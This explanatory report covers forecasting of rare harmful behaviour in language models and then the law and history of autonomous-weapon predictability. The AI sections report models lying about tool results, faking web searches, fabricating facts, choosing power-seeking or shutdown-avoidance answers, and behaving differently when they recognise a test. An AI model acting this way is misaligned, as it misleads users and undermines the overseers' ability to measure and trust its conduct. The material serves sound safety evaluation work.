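ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

In terms of p, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.01% and the highest is 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p is 4 at one prompt in 100 and 3 at one in 1,000, so the factor is 0.75:

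| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Testers who drew only one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would have at least about a 90% chance of not seeing the behaviour. They could still learn from the forecast that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces it about once in 50 attempts.

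The forecast is also sensitive to chance variation in the measurements. If the highest measured value had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 5.9% instead of 2.1%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces but does not remove this problem. The Gumbel assumption may also be wrong, because the true distribution could belong to one of the other two families, which have a heavier tail or a fixed upper limit. Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls in a regular way as training continues, since searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the assumption, but it still has to be tested against data.

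### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training.

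The tail method, which fits a line to the highest scores, missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these misses concerned tiny probabilities, and the average error in probability was below 0.02. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and 86% were within a factor of 10 when the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

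The direction of the error also matters for a safety decision. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The method was better than the bell curve at forecasting how many prompts would cross a danger threshold, such as a 50% chance of revealing a key word, when such prompts were too rare for the test to measure. With 1,000 test prompts, its forecasts missed by an average factor of about 6, compared with about 11,000 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer over the whole period of use. This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.002% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

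In a further experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model, and forecast the highest probability of the bad answer across tens of thousands of such prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. In the cases that matter most, where the bad answer was not the more likely one under any tested prompt, the two methods' errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

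All these forecasts concern prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so they show that the tail of a sample can be extrapolated, but not that the sample resembles what users will type. The largest extrapolation was also less than a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. The researchers did not check the method over that range because generating the comparison data would have cost too much.

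### Cheaper measurements of small probabilities

Drawing thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, but testing only one can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

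Their cheaper method is importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version of it, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much likelier it made them. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the real model and q(x) its probability under the unsafe one, then

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [ p(x) / q(x) ] × h(x),

where k is the number of answers and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the real model. Among 500 answers, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the researchers would most likely have seen none. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

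They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. A measured probability therefore applies only to the wording tested, and a forecast for real use needs a sample of the wordings people choose.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1³, or 0.1%. At each stage, a program generates new prompts similar to those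 that produced the longest answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings drawn from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that the results are not estimates of how often this happens in use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model on the market already has a sample of what people type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting misbehaviour from such a sample. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next answer, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful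 content to lying about what a tool returned. The forecast for each kind is the share of answers that show it. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

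| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This occurred at 21 times the forecast rate, and the forecast was also wrong about whether the rate would rise or fall.

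Across the releases, most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. OpenAI compared replay with its usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

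Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in categories whose rates changed by at least half, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11. Forecasts are most useful for those categories, but a developer does not know beforehand which they will be. Replay is therefore better for warning of large changes than for refining rates that are already fairly stable.

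To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors persisted, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the software. One weakness of the check is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so if it misses a lie in one, it will probably miss it in the other.

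Replay also cannot measure very rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Detecting new kinds of misbehaviour takes still more data, because someone has to notice the pattern. OpenAI assumed that its audit would detect a new kind after ten examples. With about 700,000 conversations, it could rule out only new kinds with a rate above about 3 in 100,000, roughly seven times the zero-failure bound for a sample of that size. Tail extrapolation could extend the forecast to lower rates, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as in importance sampling.

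Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the company also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own data to 2.44 with WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents and tools as for the others. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had at most two user messages, so a tester can learn little from them about a model that works through a long task.

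### Predictors trained on test results

Replay gives an average rate for each kind of misbehaviour, but a user or an operator may want to know whether the model will fail at a particular task. To predict this, researchers train a separate predictor, often called an assessor, on descriptions of past test tasks and whether the model succeeded at each. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes several kinds of assessor, from a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to a small language model. An assessor estimates the probability of success on a new task without running the original model, so an operator can send risky tasks to a person.

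An assessor needs failures to learn from. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, a table of 5,000 results contains about five examples, too few to show what the failures have in common. Assessors are therefore better suited to predicting ordinary errors than rare dangerous acts. They may also work poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, trains them on one set of exam questions and also tests them on a different set.

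In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models were poor at predicting how often they would show various behaviours. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.04 when a model had only an abstract description of the behaviour. It rose to 0.19 when the model also had a record of its past behaviour, and was 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. A different model given the same records reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the records, and the models had no special insight into themselves.

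Running the models on newly written scenarios worked no better on average than asking them how they would behave, with a correlation of 0.14. But it was more informative than asking for harmful actions by agents, the behaviour that worries developers most, where the correlation reached 0.56.

Models are somewhat better at judging how they will do on a particular task, depending on what they are asked. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's ratings of its own ability and of the effort a task requires usually separated failures from successes better than its stated confidence did. An earlier study by Kadavath and colleagues, summarised in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), found that larger models predicted their own results more accurately, but that this skill did not carry over well to unfamiliar kinds of task.

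People do not solve this problem, because they make poor use of a question's difficulty when they look for a model's errors. Of the three options, an outside predictor with a good test record therefore has the most evidence behind it, although a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Changing users, long tasks and other agents

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the sample. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than rates varied between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Users may give a more capable model tasks that nobody tried with the old one. People who want harmful answers also pass on the wordings that work, which raises the share of dangerous prompts after the forecast is made.

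Replay tests one answer at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a long task. If each action had an independent 0.01% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in a 500-action task would be about 5%. Real actions are not independent, because an agent that has found a forbidden method may keep using it. A tester has to let the agent continue and give its commands realistic responses without letting them reach real systems.

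OpenAI tried using a language model to imitate those responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier responses and read-only network services. A second model, the judge, had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, while guessing would give 50%. This is a good result for coding, but OpenAI had tuned the imitator against this judge, and another judge might detect differences that this one missed.

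Replaying single conversations also omits messages from other agents, such as those that shaped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Forecasting how a group of agents will behave therefore requires trials with the whole group.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured the signs of this in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitoring software also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will score or oversee its work:

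| Source of transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The near-perfect scores in the first column are partly due to obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, which the copy had been asked to look for. The scores show that a model could recognise these tests, but not whether it did so while working on them.

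Training can make models recognise tests more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning a test in 20% of cases to 80% on one set of artificial scenarios during the later stages of its training. The scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used to train it.

A model's ability to recognise tests distorts a forecast only if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%, less than a third of the rate in real use. Running more of these tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

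Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how far they complied with requests in the two situations. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on its behaviour. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which examined six models, concludes that no single measure captures test recognition. The effect could also be small on average but large in the few scenarios that test for serious misconduct.

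One correction is to make tests look like real use. The table suggests that replay largely achieves this for chat, because the prompts are real. Ivanov claims in a forum comment to have built tests for scheming that models cannot distinguish from real use, but other researchers would need to confirm this. Another correction is to suppress the internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, then check whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so its ordinary tests had probably understated them.

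Testers could also discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but this would miss most of the affected runs if models usually recognise tests without mentioning them. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test in about one run in 80, although the separate copy identified every run as a test.

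## Autonomous weapons and the demand that their effects be foreseeable

OpenAI can correct its forecasts after seeing what a released model does. But a commander who launches a weapon that chooses its own targets has to judge the effects beforehand, because the legality of an attack depends partly on what the commander expected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments therefore want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can foresee. Diplomats have debated limits on such weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

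### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. Its computer classifies each object by features such as speed, height and path. The crew then authorises a launch or, in automatic mode, lets the computer fire unless someone stops it.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the board of inquiry's report, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

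The crew had about a minute to decide. To check the classification, they sent a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but no answer came. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

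On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

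In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review. The board found weaknesses in the identification equipment and in the exchange of information between units. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control.

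Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of no incidents, and the zero-failure bound would still have allowed a rate 60 times as high. But friendly aircraft were the targets in two of the eleven engagements, or 18%. Patriot rarely endangered a passing aircraft, but a commander had reason to doubt its decisions to fire.

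### Why the law of war requires forecasts

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensor readings match a general description of a target. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

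The ICRC bases its argument on three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at military targets. It also prohibits weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
- **Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.
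- **Precautions in attack** require commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three depend on foresight. For example, a commander who plans to release a weapon against tanks in a valley has to estimate how many civilians will be there and how often the weapon will mistake a tractor for a tank. Without the second estimate, the commander cannot weigh the expected harm against the advantage. To cancel the attack, the commander has to know in time that the weapon is about to make that mistake.

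A weapon can be lawful even when its exact effects are uncertain. Gunners lawfully fire artillery shells that scatter, but they know from long experience how widely, so they can account for this when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know even the probability of error, and a user who does not know it cannot include it in that judgement.

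The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, for ethical as well as legal reasons. For all others, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, restrictions on use where civilians are present, and supervision by people who can switch the weapon off. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed limit on targets with the example of a civilian bus. Soldiers may use the bus, which makes it a lawful target, and then return it to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank or a military radar seldom changes status like this, so the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

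### The Black Box, Unlocked

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes several things that diplomats had been calling predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs a task as well as it did in tests or earlier use. Operational predictability concerns whether someone can anticipate the system's individual actions during a mission. The study also considers whether someone can anticipate the effects of those actions.

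One of its examples is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may work exactly as it did in testing, but the people who send it in do not know what the tunnels contain, so they cannot predict which way it will turn. They may still be able to predict its effect, which is to produce a map. The same uncertainty would matter far more if the drone carried explosives and could attack people it met.

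The Patriot computer that classified the Tornado seems to have applied its criteria as its programmers intended. In Michel's terms, the failure was therefore more operational than technical, because the crew had not learned to expect the combination of those criteria and a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder.

How predictable a system is depends on its task, its surroundings and the time since testing. A narrow task leaves fewer possible actions, and a patch of open sea holds fewer surprises than a town. A mission that lasts longer or covers more ground gives the system more chances to meet something new. Test results also go out of date as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics, and a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in testing. A weapon can therefore be predictable enough for one mission but not for another, which makes it hard to draw up a fixed list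 of models to ban.

Michel pairs predictability with understandability, or how well a person can grasp why a system acts as it does. An operator who understands a system may anticipate what it will do in a situation that no test covered. The study does not set a threshold, but proposes that states agree on common terms, work out how much predictability and understandability each kind of use requires, and develop standard ways to measure both. It also recommends better testing and operator training.

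### The American approach

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it relies on testing to establish that a weapon will do what they intend.

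The tests must show that the weapon works as expected under realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Engineers must test it again after changes to its software, including changes from machine learning.

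Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a fixed site or a vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption appears to cover systems like Patriot, but the testing requirements still apply to them.

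A weapon that behaved unpredictably in realistic trials ought to fail under the directive, so the ICRC and the Pentagon should often reach the same answer. But under the directive, the military judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and a later administration can change the policy. A treaty, by contrast, would bind all the states that join it and give others grounds to object. A treaty ban would still need a test to identify the weapons it covers, and only the state that owns a weapon is likely to have the test results.

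### How much predictability is enough

The UN drafts use qualitative terms to say how foreseeable a weapon's effects must be. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects. Critics of a ban can object that prohibiting unpredictable weapons would restrain nobody, because no government will call its own weapon unpredictable. A numerical limit would soon be wrong for some uses, since an error rate that is tolerable at sea may be unlawful in a town.

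Supporters of a ban can answer that the law of war already depends on words that set no numerical threshold. Military lawyers apply the word "excessive" in the proportionality rule, and courts can judge a commander who ignored it. A ban would also place the burden of proof on the developer, because a state would have to produce evidence that it could foresee a weapon's effects and could no longer treat a lack of evidence as permission.

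The critics' stronger argument is that frightened soldiers also misidentify targets, and nobody can predict exactly what they will do either. If an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians on average than soldiers do, banning it because of its occasional inexplicable errors could lead to more deaths. The United States made a version of this argument before the November conference, saying that good use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

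That argument depends on data from conditions like those of the next attack, and an average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur together. Soldiers mostly make mistakes separately, and officers can intervene after the first few. Copies of one weapon run the same software, as robotaxis on the same release do, and may all misjudge the same kind of vehicle at about the same time.

### Limits on area, time and targets

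Limits on where and how long a weapon may search reduce the number of things it can mistake for a target. In an invented example, civilian lorries enter an area at a rate of one per 2 square kilometres per hour, and the weapon wrongly attacks 1% of the lorries it sees:

| Area and duration | Lorries | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km² for 1 hour | 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 km² for 24 hours | 48 | 0.48 |
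| 100 km² for 24 hours | 1,200 | 12 |
| 4 km² for 1 hour, with 50 times the usual traffic | 100 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the limits cut the expected number from 12 to 0.02 without any improvement in the weapon, and a commander can set them without understanding its software. This is why the ICRC puts so much weight on them. In the last row the limits are the same, but traffic is 50 times what the commander forecast, as could happen in an hour when people flee a nearby town along the road. A short mission helps here too, because the commander's information has less time to go out of date.

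Limits on targets work only if the weapon can recognise those targets. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was defending a small area against anti-radiation missiles, which are about as clearly military as a target can be, but the restriction failed because its computer classified a friendly aircraft as one. Limits of all three kinds make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, but evidence is still needed about how the weapon classifies the objects it detects.

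### Opponents who adapt

An autonomous weapon can make more errors in combat than in tests, because testers only sample the conditions it might face, and an enemy can choose the ones it handles worst. In another invented example, a weapon has to tell real targets from ten kinds of decoy. It wrongly attacks nine of the kinds 1% of the time and the tenth 41% of the time. A test that uses all ten equally often gives an average error rate of 5%. If the enemy discovers this weakness and uses only the tenth kind, the error rate rises to 41%. If the testers had never thought of that decoy, they would have measured an error rate of 1%.

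Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days improving a system that detected people, while US Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to detect walking people, so testing it with more of them would have raised confidence in it without revealing the problem.

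Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against adaptive adversaries. The most convincing test gives a separate team time, money and a reward for defeating the weapon, as the Marines had on a small scale. Even then, the result covers only the tricks that one team found before deployment. An enemy in a long war has more time and better reasons to look for others, so testing has to continue after the weapon enters service. Enemies also deceive human gunners and pilots, so the argument by critics of autonomous weapons that no test can establish predictability in war would apply to people too. It matters how quickly the users would notice the deception, because a weapon that selects its own targets while out of contact may repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

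### Predictable to the user or to the enemy

Armed forces have a reason to resist predictability, since an enemy who knows what a weapon will do can avoid or mislead it. But a weapon can be more predictable to its user than to the enemy, because the user knows its software, settings and test record, while the enemy usually has only earlier attacks to go on.

A weapon's effects can also be predictable when its route is not. Suppose a weapon can reach a radar station by two routes, and the enemy can defend only one. It gets through 20% of the time on the defended route and 80% on the other. If it always takes the same route, the enemy will learn to defend that one, and its success rate will fall to 20%. If it picks a route at random, it succeeds half the time, whichever route the enemy defends. Its user cannot predict the route but can forecast the outcome better, because the enemy's choice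 no longer affects the chance of success. This is compatible with the ICRC's demand as long as both routes keep civilians equally safe.

The separation is harder to maintain for the rules a weapon uses to choose targets. The user must know them, and the enemy can work them out by watching the weapon in use or by capturing one. An enemy who learns that a weapon spares anything that looks like an ambulance may paint its lorries to look like ambulances, even though this is a war crime. Activists similarly used traffic cones to exploit robotaxis' caution. Secrecy delays the enemy's discovery of the rules, but it also prevents other states from checking whether a weapon meets any legal standard of predictability.

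Sometimes a user benefits if others, including the enemy, can predict what the weapon will do. An air-defence system that fires only inside an announced zone lets neutral and even hostile aircraft stay clear, which reduces the risk of an unwanted battle. The F-16 pilot who attacked the Patriot radar was on the same side as its crew but could not tell what the Patriot system was about to do.

### The UN talks after November 2026

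The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols and has 128 member states. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement.

The elements include a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript from that day, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The definition doesn't cover an attack on a particular group of targets that people have chosen, such as one formation of vehicles. It applies if people specify only a class of target and the system decides which objects belong to it.

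*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account of the result. To help ensure compliance with the law, the elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They also call for measures against excessive trust in machines, the problem that the Patriot inquiries identified, and rule out shifting responsibility to a machine.

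The treatment of predictability became weaker during the talks. In its August paper, the ICRC had welcomed a draft that prohibited using autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. That wording mostly restates existing law. The ICRC's own proposal would go further and ban unpredictable weapons themselves, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC complained that this ban was missing from the final text despite wide support. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cites diplomatic sources who attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the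 last minute.

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Members then brought competing plans to the review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November:

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
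|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted | Document whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. At the September meeting, Russia also saw no convincing case for new limits and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Türkiye accepted the elements only on the understanding that they created no new obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to either, outsiders could do little to check a state's claims about predictability.

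Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with the compromise in the last row of the table. The expert group will draft a document and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called this "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

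Her point is correct but easy to overrate, because the group must agree its recommendation by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel can each block it. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. Its supporters can point to the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which came before anyone had used them in war and had 111 parties by May 2026. But that ban covers weapons designed to blind people permanently, which are easier to define than unpredictable weapons. The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027, and the ICRC is still asking states to include the ban on unpredictable weapons in the text.
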